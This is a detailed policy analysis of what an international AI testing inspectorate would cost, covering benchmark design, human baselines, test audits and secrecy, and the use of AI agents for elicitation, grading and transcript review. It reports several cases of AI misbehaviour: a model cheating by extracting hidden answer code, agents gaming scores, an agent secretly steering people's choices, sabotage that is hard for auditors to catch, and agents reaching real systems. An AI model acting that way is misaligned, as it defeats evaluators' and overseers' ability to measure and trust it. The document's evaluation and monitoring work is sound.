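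Epoch AI's dealings with OpenAI show how such terms can become a problem even for a careful organisation. OpenAI paid for the creation of the original FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this publicly and did not have it when it first announced the test. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know who was paying. Epoch AI has since promised to improve its disclosure. OpenAI paid for writing the test rather than running it, but a similar discovery would do more harm to a body that certifies models for governments.

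Paying full price does not make an inspectorate independent either. Kassianik and colleagues used ordinary paid access, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the hacking challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%. The two runs cost $1.64 and $1.55, but they did not show what the models could do. To measure that, an inspectorate would need versions that do not refuse.

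The agreement between states could require developers to supply that version at a fixed price, with a guaranteed speed and no say over publication. The inspectorate could pay for its core tests from its regular budget, at $50,000 to $200,000 per domain, and accept free computing only for extra runs that it could do without. Week-long tasks would be hard to fund this way, because few international bodies could pay $1 million to $4 million to test one model in one domain. Member states could instead charge every developer a fee based on its revenue and put the money into a common fund before testing began, so that a developer would pay the same whether its model passed or failed.

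## What does it cost to write, check and replace the tests?

An inspectorate would spend about $800,000 to write, time and check a set of 50 tasks that each take a skilled person 16 hours. It would need a set like this for every domain it tests, and if models keep improving at the recent pace, it would have to replace about 90% of the tasks each year. Costs rise almost in proportion to task length, and tasks have to get longer as models improve, so test design would become more expensive even if the inspectorate tested no more models.

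### From a threat to a working task

Test design starts with choosing a threat, such as a small group using a model to shut down a power grid. Staff break the attack into steps, identify the steps that stop most people, and write tasks for those. METR asked outside writers to do something similar. According to its *Specification*, a writer's plan might cover the task's steps, the hardest of them, the time and money a person would need, and whether a program or a human would do the scoring. An inspectorate would also have to persuade its member states that it had picked the right threats, which could take longer than writing the tasks.

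METR offered a bounty for the next steps, which are writing the task and building its environment. The standard rate was $300 for every hour a professional would need to complete the task, so a 16-hour task would earn $4,800. METR sometimes offered more for an especially valuable task. It had paid out over $100,000 before it closed the scheme to new submissions in November 2024. At the standard rate, $100,000 would buy about 330 hours of tasks, or 20 tasks of 16 hours.

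The writer had to share the bounty with a tester, because METR usually wanted someone else to attempt the task before accepting it. METR's *Quality Assurance* explains that early versions of a task often have missing files or loopholes. The tester had to be fairly skilled in the field, know nothing about the solution, and record progress about every half hour. If the tester of a 16-hour task takes $1,600 ($100 an hour), the writer keeps $3,200, which pays for 32 hours at the same rate. That seems like little time to build a practice network with several computers and realistic defences, so the bounty is probably a low estimate of what cyber tasks cost.

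For very long tasks, METR accepted a shorter check. The tester, sometimes given hints or part of the solution, read the instructions, explored the files, described an approach and estimated how long the whole task would take. This saves money, but an error near the end of the task could easily go unnoticed.

The need to save money also affects the design of the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which describes METR's method of comparing AI agents with people, reports that very few of its tasks punish a single mistake, partly because such tasks would make human baselines more expensive. The tasks are also scored automatically, involve no other agents and take place in environments that rarely change. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. A test made of tidy tasks may therefore overstate what a model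 could do in a real attack, where one mistake can alert the defenders.

Borrowing tests from other organisations is cheaper than writing new ones, but it still takes work. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of running a shared collection of more than 70 tests, with funding from Britain's AI Security Institute. Volunteers rewrote published tests to run on the institute's Inspect software, working in five-week groups with one manager for every five to ten engineers. Assuming an engineer works ten hours a week and adapts one test in the five weeks, each test takes 50 hours plus the manager's time.

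### Timing skilled people

Human baselines are the most expensive part of test design. The formula is:

baseline cost = tasks × people per task × hours per task × hourly pay

The costs below are for 50 tasks, with three people per task at an assumed $150 an hour. The last column gives the cost of getting three successes per task, assuming that half of all attempts fail and that failed attempts last as long as successful ones.

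| Length of each task | Person-hours | Cost of three attempts per task | Cost of three successes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 150 | $22,500 | $45,000 |
| 8 hours | 1,200 | $180,000 | $360,000 |
| 16 hours | 2,400 | $360,000 | $720,000 |
| 40 hours | 6,000 | $900,000 | $1.8 million |
| 160 hours | 24,000 | $3.6 million | $7.2 million |

The $150 is close to what METR has offered. In its undated advert *Contractor Software Engineers*, METR sets a base rate of $100 an hour. Everyone who succeeds gets a bonus of $50 for each hour the task takes on average, and the fastest gets another $100 for each of those hours. If three people spend 16 hours each on a task and one succeeds, METR pays $7,200 for 48 hours, or $150 an hour. If all three succeed, it pays about $183 an hour.

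A failure rate of one half is also realistic. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Of the 558 attempts at tasks longer than a minute or so, 286 succeeded. Almost all the hours went into those longer tasks, so each success took nearly nine hours of paid work on average. On the longest tasks the success rate was often below 50%. A METR researcher, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, put the cost of the baselines at over $150,000, not counting bounties and software. (HCAST is METR's main collection of software tasks.) That is at least $59 an hour, well below the advertised rate, perhaps because METR had recently raised its pay.

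Some of those failures came from the pay scheme, because contractors could earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving to an easier task. METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts only, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that counting the failures would raise models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The rate at which horizons double barely changed in any version of the analysis.

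This matters more to an inspectorate than to researchers who study trends. If states agree to restrict models with a horizon above eight hours, an error of that size could give a model with a true horizon of eight hours a measured horizon of anywhere from 3.5 to 18 hours. More attempts would narrow the random part of the error, but the states would still have to agree on whose working speed defines eight hours. On a handful of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software. One job took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

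It is also getting harder to find suitable people to time on the tasks. METR forbids its contractors to use language models during an attempt. Programmers who now rely on these models daily would probably be slower without them than similar programmers were in 2022, which would inflate the measured length of new tasks. METR has already had to redesign a separate study of programmers' productivity because wider use of AI was distorting who took part.

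Contests are cheaper where people can solve the tasks in an afternoon. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* offered each participant $150 for a session of four and a half hours, plus a share of $10,000 in prizes. Assuming 40 people took part, this comes to about $89 per person-hour. But many FrontierMath problems take a specialist longer than the session, and the hardest take days, so a contest like this can't measure how long people need to solve them.

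Long baselines also take months to collect. With 30 contractors each working ten hours a week, the inspectorate would need 20 weeks to collect the 6,000 hours for a set of 40-hour tasks, and models' time horizons can double in that time.

### Too few long tasks

METR's task collection, probably the best known of its kind, has very few long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded it from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31, one fewer than before, and the other 26 have estimated times. Only 5 of the 228 tasks run 16 hours or longer, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

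Estimates of how long a task takes a person can be badly wrong. The contributor who wrote the notes on METR's paper had supplied a task that nobody in METR's trials completed. METR therefore relied mainly on the hours reported by the contributor's own tester, and both the contributor and the tester earned more if they reported more hours. The contributor vouches for the tester's honesty but dislikes the incentive. METR's data also listed 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 for the hard one, which can't be right. Leaving out all the estimated tasks hardly changed the overall trend, probably because models at the time failed most of them. Today's models succeed at many of those tasks, so errors in the estimates now matter more.

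With so few long tasks, the results are imprecise for the strongest models. METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. An inspectorate with a threshold of eight hours (480 minutes) could not have determined whether this model was above or below it.

### How many tasks turn out to be faulty

Audits of well-known tests have found errors in about 30% or more of the tasks they examined, even though experts had checked these tasks before publication.

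| Test | What the audit covered | Tasks with errors |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suite | All 170 tasks | 55 (32%), of which METR removed 15 |
| FrontierMath | All 350 problems | 147 (42%), of which Epoch AI removed 12 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 problems that models often failed | At least 59.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Estimate for the whole set | About 30% |

METR removed 15 of the 55 tasks and rewrote the definitions of the other 40, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring was wrong or a model could cheat. For another 13 tasks, it changed only the time estimate. The FrontierMath numbers come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which records 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones in June 2026.

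SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. Kwa and colleagues note that its makers filtered the problems to make sure that each one was clear and that a program could check the answers. In an audit in February 2026, OpenAI still found test cases that rejected correct solutions. It judged 59.4% of the problems it examined to be faulty, but it examined only problems that models kept failing, so that figure would overstate the error rate for the whole set. Even if all the problems it didn't examine were perfect, about 82 of the 500 (16%) would be faulty.

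Errors of this kind make a model look weaker than it is. If those 82 problems rejected every correct answer, a perfect model would score 84%, and a government that had set its threshold at 85% would never learn that a model had crossed it. Loopholes make a model look stronger, because they let it pass without having the skill, and an inspectorate can't assume that the two effects cancel out.

A second expert can catch many of these errors fairly cheaply. METR asks writers of some tasks to submit a wrong answer, a partly right answer and their best answer, and to confirm that each gets the expected score. Collecting correct solutions from several people would be better still, since a grader often fails on answers its writer did not anticipate. If the audit takes four hours per task at $200 an hour (both assumptions), auditing 50 tasks costs $40,000, or 5% of the cost of the set.

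Tests still need checking after they go into use. Abbas and colleagues run strong models on part of each test and investigate whenever the score differs from the published one by more than 5%. This happens fairly often because authors leave out details of how they ran the model. Some manual checks, such as reading the records of attempts, have to happen again whenever somebody updates the test.

### Keeping the tests secret

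To keep answers out of models' training data, METR told its writers not to describe their tasks online, to keep their files private, and to avoid AI assistants unless they were sure the company would not train on what they typed. Following these rules costs little, but METR can't easily check whether writers do. Of the 170 tasks in its first suite, only 32 were HCAST tasks it classed as fully private, although it had also kept 66 very short tasks unpublished. The METR researcher who replied to the contributor wished for 170 good private tasks but said there had not been time to make them.

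Keeping test questions from the developer being tested is harder than keeping them off the internet. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI cannot share the questions and answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. In Tier 4, the most difficult part of FrontierMath, OpenAI had the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48, while Epoch AI held back the other 20, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

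Epoch AI held back some problems from OpenAI, which makes it possible to look for signs of leakage. In at least one of two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems that OpenAI had not seen (25%) and three of the 28 it had seen (11%). A model that had memorised the answers would do better on the problems its developer had seen. These are small numbers from one model, but holding back part of a test is a cheap safeguard that any inspectorate could copy.

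An inspectorate should own its tests, which rules out letting a developer commission them. It also has to consider where the model runs, because a developer can in principle read any tasks sent to a model on its own servers. Abbas and colleagues want a trusted central protocol for private test sets, because researchers now restrict access in many different ways. An international inspectorate could run one, provided that rival states trusted it not to pass the tasks to their competitors.

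### How often the tests need replacing

Epoch AI declared FrontierMath's Tier 4 saturated 14 months after its launch. Epoch AI had commissioned the problems from researchers and brought several dozen of those researchers together for two days to finish the set. On launch day in July 2025, the best score was 6.25%, according to the Manifold forecasting page *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, solving 40 of its 41 private problems.

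METR's tasks stayed useful for slightly less time. METR published its first suite in March 2025, and even the enlarged version was nearly saturated 11 months later, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

If a set of 50 tasks lasts 14 months, the inspectorate has to replace 86% of it (12 ÷ 14), or 43 tasks, each year. It would also have to replace tasks that prove beyond repair. Epoch AI removed 3% of its problems and METR 9% of its tasks, so two to four more seems a fair allowance. The total is about 46 tasks a year, or a little over 90% of the set.

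The next table estimates the cost of one task. It uses METR's bounty rate for writing and, for timing, assumes three attempts, successful or not, at $150 an hour. The staff time, 1.25 hours for every hour of task length at $200 an hour, is an assumption.

| Work | Per hour of task length | 16-hour task | 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, building the environment and a test run | $300 | $4,800 | $12,000 |
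| Timing three people | $450 | $7,200 | $18,000 |
| Staff time to choose the threat, check the grader, keep the task secret and retire it | $250 | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $1,000 | $16,000 | $40,000 |

At $1,000 for each hour of task length, replacing 46 tasks costs about $740,000 a year if each task takes 16 hours and $1.8 million if each takes 40. An inspectorate that tested 15 models a year would spend about $49,000 per model on replacing the 16-hour tasks, which is roughly the low estimate for running such a test. It would pay this for each domain.

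These figures assume that new tasks are the same length as the old ones, but tasks would have to get longer to keep up with the models. In METR's data, time horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 at the slower rate and 6.9 at the faster one. The 16-hour tasks would therefore have to be replaced next year with tasks of 58 or 110 hours, and the annual bill would be $2.7 million or $5.1 million. If horizons doubled every 89 days, as METR finds for models since 2024, costs would be multiplied by 17.

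An inspectorate could replace its tests less often than researchers do. Researchers want to follow the trend, so they need tasks that the best models still fail. An inspectorate mainly needs to know whether a model has crossed an agreed threshold, and a model that solves every task above the threshold has clearly crossed it. Saturation then matters less, and the inspectorate could keep the same tasks until their answers leaked. But governments would probably want a higher threshold as soon as most new models had crossed the old one.

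The inspectorate could also use tasks that already have an answer key. METR reports that in a test called MirrorCode, AI agents completed weeks-long programming tasks, such as rebuilding a 16,000-line program. The original program presumably shows what the copy should do, so nobody has to write the solution. Unsolved mathematics problems work in a similar way. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that a program checks each proposed solution to an open problem, and a mathematician then confirms it. But nobody knows how long a person would need to solve an open problem, so success on one can show that a model is very capable but can't place it on a scale of human hours.

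### Can AI write and check the tests?

Inspectorates have a strong reason to try, since the people who can write good tests are scarce. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that the organisation is struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

AI has already written some usable but very simple tests. For its first suite, METR produced 71 tasks that take a person seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password. The METR researcher who replied to the contributor said that Claude wrote many of them. METR's staff then tried every task and dropped those that more than one person failed, which left 66, or 93%. That is a good rate, but it includes the human-written tasks, and people still had to check all 71.

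Designing a whole evaluation is much harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's newest measurements, which include longer and more open-ended work. In one exercise, models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These two findings are hard to reconcile unless a design can clear METR's bar without being useful to its researchers. Models are improving quickly enough that they might produce useful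 designs within about a year, so the inspectorate should repeat the exercise before deciding how many test designers to hire.

AI looks more useful for finding errors in tests that people wrote. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were right. A month later, after human review, Epoch AI had corrected or removed 42% of the problems. The AI may have missed errors in about one problem in twelve, or the reviewers may also have fixed errors too small to count as fatal. Mathematicians still had to examine roughly 120 flagged problems. But the AI found many mistakes that the original expert checks had missed, so an inspectorate should run a similar review on every new set of tests.

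AI could also produce variants of a task that already works, by changing the names, the numbers or the layout of a practice network. This would help against leaks, because a memorised answer would no longer be correct. But variants add much less information about a model's ability than new tasks would, since a model that solves one will usually solve the others. METR therefore weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so ten variants of one task count as about three separate tasks (10 ÷ √10 = 3.2). The inspectorate would also have to check that the variants are equally hard, because guesses can be wrong, as with the 18-hour easy version in METR's data.

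The argument against relying on AI to write new tests is strongest for the abilities that worry governments most. A model that gets a step in a virology protocol wrong may write a task containing the same error, and a second model trained on similar text may fail to catch it. A model also can't reliably write the answer key for a task it can't do itself. Human writers have the same limit, but they can run an experiment or ask a colleague who knows more.

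This limit matters less where checking an answer is easier than finding it. In the cyber task with hidden text, the model that builds the network already has the text, so it can check an answer without being able to break in. Programming and mathematics have similar shortcuts, but somebody has to judge whether a written biology plan would work, or try it. An inspectorate could therefore let AI draft many of its cyber tasks and some of its AI research tasks, but would still need biologists to write and check the biology ones.

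Leaks become a greater danger if AI writes the tests. The model that writes the best tests will often be made by one of the developers under inspection, and if it runs on that developer's servers, the developer has a copy of the test from the first draft. The inspectorate could instead run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, which would be safer, but the model would probably be less capable. It could also use one developer's model to write the tests for another's, but the first developer would then have a copy of a test that its own models might later face.

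Writing and building the tests account for $300 of the $1,000 cost per hour of task length. If AI did that work for free and also halved the staff time, the cost would fall only to $575, of which $450 would be for timing people. The inspectorate could cut that part only by timing fewer people or accepting estimates, and either would make its thresholds in human hours less reliable.

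## How much of the experts' work can testing agents take over?

Testing agents could probably replace 20% to 60% of the expert-hours spent testing one model, after allowing for the extra work they create. They do best where a program can check the result, as in much of cyber, and worst where a specialist has to judge it, as in biology and open-ended AI research. The estimate covers the work from elicitation to the final report, but not writing the tests.

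### Elicitation

An agent that does elicitation follows the same routine as a human tester. It reads the record of a failed attempt, changes the prompt, the tools or the scaffold, runs the task again and keeps the change if the score rises. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists several systems that work roughly this way. In one, the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code, and their scores on software tests determine which versions are kept. Another, AIDE2, adjusts the tools and instructions of a program that runs experiments, then tries each change on separate tests to guard against changes that help only on the tasks used to develop them.

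People still choose the score that these systems try to raise. An agent may raise it in ways that have nothing to do with skill, so a tester has to check where each gain came from.

The best direct comparison of agents with paid experts comes from security testing. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked them to spend at least ten hours looking for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 computers. They gave the same task to AI agents, including two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS. Expert red-teaming of an AI model is similar work, because red teams also have to search without a fixed list of questions and decide whether each finding is real.

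In the table, the score combines how serious each finding was with how hard it was to make. Costs are for ten hours.

| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score | Cost per hour | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111 | $200 | $154 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95 | $59 | $66 |
| Average professional | 7.1 | 6.9 | 61 | $200 | $290 |
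| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 53 | $18 | $30 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, but how much cheaper it is depends on what a professional is paid. Lin and colleagues also give an average US salary for this work, which comes to about $60 an hour. At that rate, the average professional's valid findings cost $87 each, not much more than the agent's $66.

These costs exclude the work of identifying invalid findings. Five of the 11 findings from the cheaper version of ARTEMIS were invalid, compared with two of the professionals' 71. The test used models from mid-2025, and repeating it with today's models would probably favour the agents more.

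The ten professionals found 49 different weaknesses between them, but nobody found more than 13, and most appeared in only one or two people's reports. Both versions of ARTEMIS found a weakness that all the professionals missed, but missed a serious one that eight of the ten found. An inspectorate would therefore learn more from an agent and a few experts together than from either alone, which is a reason to add agents to a team before using them to reduce its size.

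The scaffold made a large difference. GPT-5 beat five of the professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, two when it ran in Codex (OpenAI's coding scaffold), and none when it ran in a third scaffold. Two other scaffolds produced refusals, although ARTEMIS used the same models without any. But on a public set of short hacking challenges, GPT-5 scored 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in an ordinary scaffold, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. Comparing scaffolds only on short tasks would have suggested that the choice hardly mattered.

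Lin and colleagues also tested whether the agent had missed some weaknesses because it lacked the skill to find them. They gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses that the professionals had found and ARTEMIS had not, at five levels of detail, with up to two hours per attempt. It found the right weakness in 8 of the 20 attempts, and found each of the four at least once. At $18 an hour, the test cost at most about $730 in tokens. But the hints relied on answers that human experts had already found. For a dangerous ability that nobody has yet seen in a model, an expert would have to guess where to look.

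Agents can also review failed attempts while people make the changes. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes a system that reads the records of many attempts and reports what went wrong. In a trial, professional engineers received a report from this system or a rival one, without knowing which, and had an hour and a half or two hours to improve a scaffold. Ten two-hour rounds would take an engineer 20 hours per model, which seems a realistic target for elicitation in fields where software can score the results.

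### Running the tests

Agents can already do most of the work of running a test. They set up the computers, start the attempts, watch for crashes and restart what fails. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two AI research papers that were not yet public, with six days and $3,000 of model credit for each. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty graphics-chip servers and ran hundreds of experiments. They overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the scaffold, which the researchers fixed. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this before the study, 9 expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

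The agents were much worse at managing their time and token budgets. One used just over a third of its tokens and the other 40%, although their instructions encouraged them to use the rest. Both ended their early exploration much sooner than they had planned, one after five hours instead of 42. The agents rated their own first final drafts below the standard for acceptance when they submitted them, and the researchers had to extend the deadline by 24 hours to see whether the agents could do better.

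A testing agent with the same habits would stop early and report a low score for the model under test. An ordinary program can easily prevent this fault by keeping each attempt running until it has used a minimum number of tokens, though a person still has to choose that minimum.

### Grading

When a cyber task requires finding hidden text, a short program can grade the answer without AI. Agents save more time on tasks where a person would otherwise have to read each attempt. For those tasks, the grader is usually a model that grades each attempt against a written marking guide.

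Automated graders agree with people most of the time on everyday computer tasks. In *Hippo* (2026), two people read 200 recorded runs of agents using websites and judged whether each success was genuine or lucky. An automated grader matched them on 183 of 194 runs (94%), but on only 85% of runs involving maps. The comparison excludes six runs on which the two people disagreed or could not decide, which were probably among the hardest to judge.

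The design of the grader also affects the score. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) examined tools that attack models automatically and report how often the attacks succeed. Fixed rules for recognising a success agreed with an independent AI check 72% of the time, while AI graders written for each kind of attack agreed 89% of the time. But the fixed rules were better for four kinds of attack.

When success is rare, a grader with a 6% error rate can greatly overcount successes. Suppose a model succeeds on 20 of 1,000 attempts and the grader marks 6% of both successes and failures wrongly. The grader will report about 78 successes (20 × 0.94 + 980 × 0.06), almost four times the true number. A specialist who reads only those 78 attempts can remove the false successes, and will miss only about one true success. At 15 minutes per attempt, this takes about 20 hours, compared with 250 hours to read all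 1,000.

That saving depends on the grader being right 94% of the time, and the evidence for that accuracy comes from web tasks. Written biology plans are much harder to mark, so an inspectorate would have to compare the grader's marks with those of biologists before relying on it. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published a statistical method for testing automated graders.

### Reading the transcripts

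Testers read transcripts, the full records of attempts, to check for broken tools, refusals and cheating. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts and reports refusals, tool faults and other problems among them. One model submitted a refusal as its answer on about 30% of its tasks, which a score alone would have counted as failure. If each transcript has 30 pages and each page takes two minutes, reading all 6,390 would take four person-years.

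Agents help with this by scanning transcripts. A scanner is usually a model that receives a transcript and a description of one kind of problem, then flags the passages where that problem seems to occur. Inspect Scout, an open-source program that AISI built with the company Meridian Labs, can run scanners on thousands of transcripts. NIST contributed to a joint paper with AISI that recommends repeatedly testing and revising each scanner.

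In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built scanners to detect four problems that make a test unreliable. They ran the scanners with two models (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and compared the results with the judgements of five human reviewers on 742 transcripts. The table shows the share of real problems that the scanners caught.

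| Problem | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 | Either model | Flags from either model that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer was available to the model | 70% | 42% | 75% | About 36% |
| The task could be guessed | 93% | 44% | 93% | About 59% |
| The answer format was unclear | 25% | 45% | 61% | About 30% |
| A tool or the environment failed | 74% | 17% | 78% | About 15% |

The last column is calculated from the F1 score that Mohl and colleagues report, which combines the share of problems caught (R) with the share of flags that are right (P). Solving for P gives P = F1 × R ÷ (2R − F1). For tool failures, a person would check about seven flags to find one real problem. The scanners did worst there, probably because they did not know which failures the test's designers had intended.

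These results may overstate the scanners' accuracy, because the reviewers could see the scanners' output when they marked the transcripts. But human reviewers miss things, so some of the scanners' apparent errors may have been real problems.

Even imperfect scanners save a lot of reading. If 100 of 1,000 transcripts contained a leaked answer and both models scanned them all, then at the rates Mohl and colleagues measured, the scanners would flag 75 of the 100 and 20% of the other 900, or 180. A person would read 255 transcripts instead of 1,000 and miss 25 real cases. That loss is acceptable for checking whether a test works, but much less acceptable for finding out whether a model did something dangerous once.

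Scanners also catch some faults that experts miss. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) compares an automated audit of tests with expert review. In one task, the reference answer silently left out two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five AI models noticed this, but the experts did not. In another task, the experts had added a rule about the answer's format that was arguably unnecessary, because the grader already accepted both formats.

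Long attempts are harder for everyone to review. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, examined a single AI research attempt that generated 13 million tokens, 89% of them from assistants the main agent had delegated work to. Reading it all would take 650 hours, at 0.75 words per token and 250 words a minute. Their software puts the attempt on a timeline, labels each phase and links every label to the original text. Using it, they found that the agents had spent most of their effort on routine operations and on writing the paper, with little sign of a sustained search for new ideas.

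Pilditch and colleagues warn that such labels can be wrong even when several models agree on them, and they leave it to the reviewer to decide what the evidence supports. When people read long records, splitting the time among several reviewers seems to help. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), the pooled results of three 30-minute reviews scored 39%, against 25% for a single 90-minute review, although the pooling assumed that somebody could pick out the best diagnosis.

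Developers already rely on scanning far more heavily than a test body should. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, says that Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of internal agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. AI filters and summarises the flags before people see them, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not test those steps extensively. An inspectorate that copied this arrangement would save almost all the reading time but have little idea what it had missed.

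### Judging the result

People still decide what a result means, and their decision sometimes changes the result more than any other step does. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

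| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | |

A government with a threshold of 40 hours would clear this model under METR's usual method and restrict it under either of the other two. Software can help find the cheating, but it cannot settle which method is right. Counting cheating as failure suits a test of what a model can do honestly, but in a security test, a model that breaks into the grading system has shown a relevant ability.

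METR did not treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. An inspectorate with experienced evaluators could make the same kind of judgement, but it would have difficulty defending a decision that rested on the developer's own scores.

In Kirgis and colleagues' study, researchers who had spent months on the same two questions graded the agents' papers as conference submissions. They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents had proposed ideas similar to the researchers' own, but tested them on small or artificial data and dropped them too soon. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex gave much the same result. The sample is very small, the graders knew that AI had written the papers, and newer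 models have come out since. Still, the agents finished the engineering but fell far short of a useful answer.

AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, but it listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that too much weight. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the stricter AI reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

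Expert grading of this kind takes days per paper, which is one reason Kirgis and colleagues studied only two. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) adds that judging whether an evaluation is good is difficult and subjective even for experts.

An agent's recommendation can also sway the person who signs the report. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. An inspectorate could reduce this risk by having its specialists write down their own conclusions before they see the agent's, though the agent would then save them less time.

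### What happened in software work

Software developers' use of AI agents shows that speeding up part of a job can raise finished output by much less. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%, interactive agents raised it by 140%, and agents that work alone raised it by 180%. But the developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan's summary. The number of new apps in the main app stores rose, but downloads did not rise to match.

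Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25, a low value. A standard formula with this elasticity, and with equal weight on AI effort (A) and human effort (H), shows what it implies:

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A and H both start at 1 and A doubles, output rises by 21%. If A grows without limit, output rises by only 26%, because H stays fixed. These figures assume equal weights. With 70% of the weight on AI effort, the limit would be 49%.

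Part of this pattern should carry over to testing. Agents can produce ten times as many attempts, but the specialists who judge those attempts have no more hours than before. An inspectorate could end up with far more transcripts but about the same number of reports that anyone would vouch for.

The exact figures for software don't carry over to capability testing. A software release also depends on customers, budgets and plans, and a software developer may have no reason to publish more often. The number of models that AI developers release determines how many reports an inspectorate has to write, so the inspectorate can use the time agents save to test each model more thoroughly. Software can also grade many cyber tasks without waiting for a person. The comparison fits biology best, because a specialist has to read the plan however quickly an agent produced it.

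### The work that agents add

The agents need human supervision. In the security study, a member of the research team watched every agent session live, ready to stop it, while one of the university's IT staff monitored the network. Ten hours of testing took 20 hours of staff time. At an assumed $50 an hour, that adds $1,000 to the $590 for tokens. The total of $1,590 is only about a fifth less than the $2,000 paid to a professional. Lin and colleagues supervised the agents this closely because real people depended on the network. An inspectorate that uses sealed practice networks can watch less closely, and one person can follow several agents at once.

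Supervision may still have to cover nights and weekends. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Round-the-clock supervision takes 8,760 hours a year, or about 5.5 person-years, although people on call can do other work between alerts.

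In incidents in 2026, agents under test reached real systems. An inspectorate would therefore also have to isolate its testing agents, which hold the tasks and the answers, from the internet and from the models they test.

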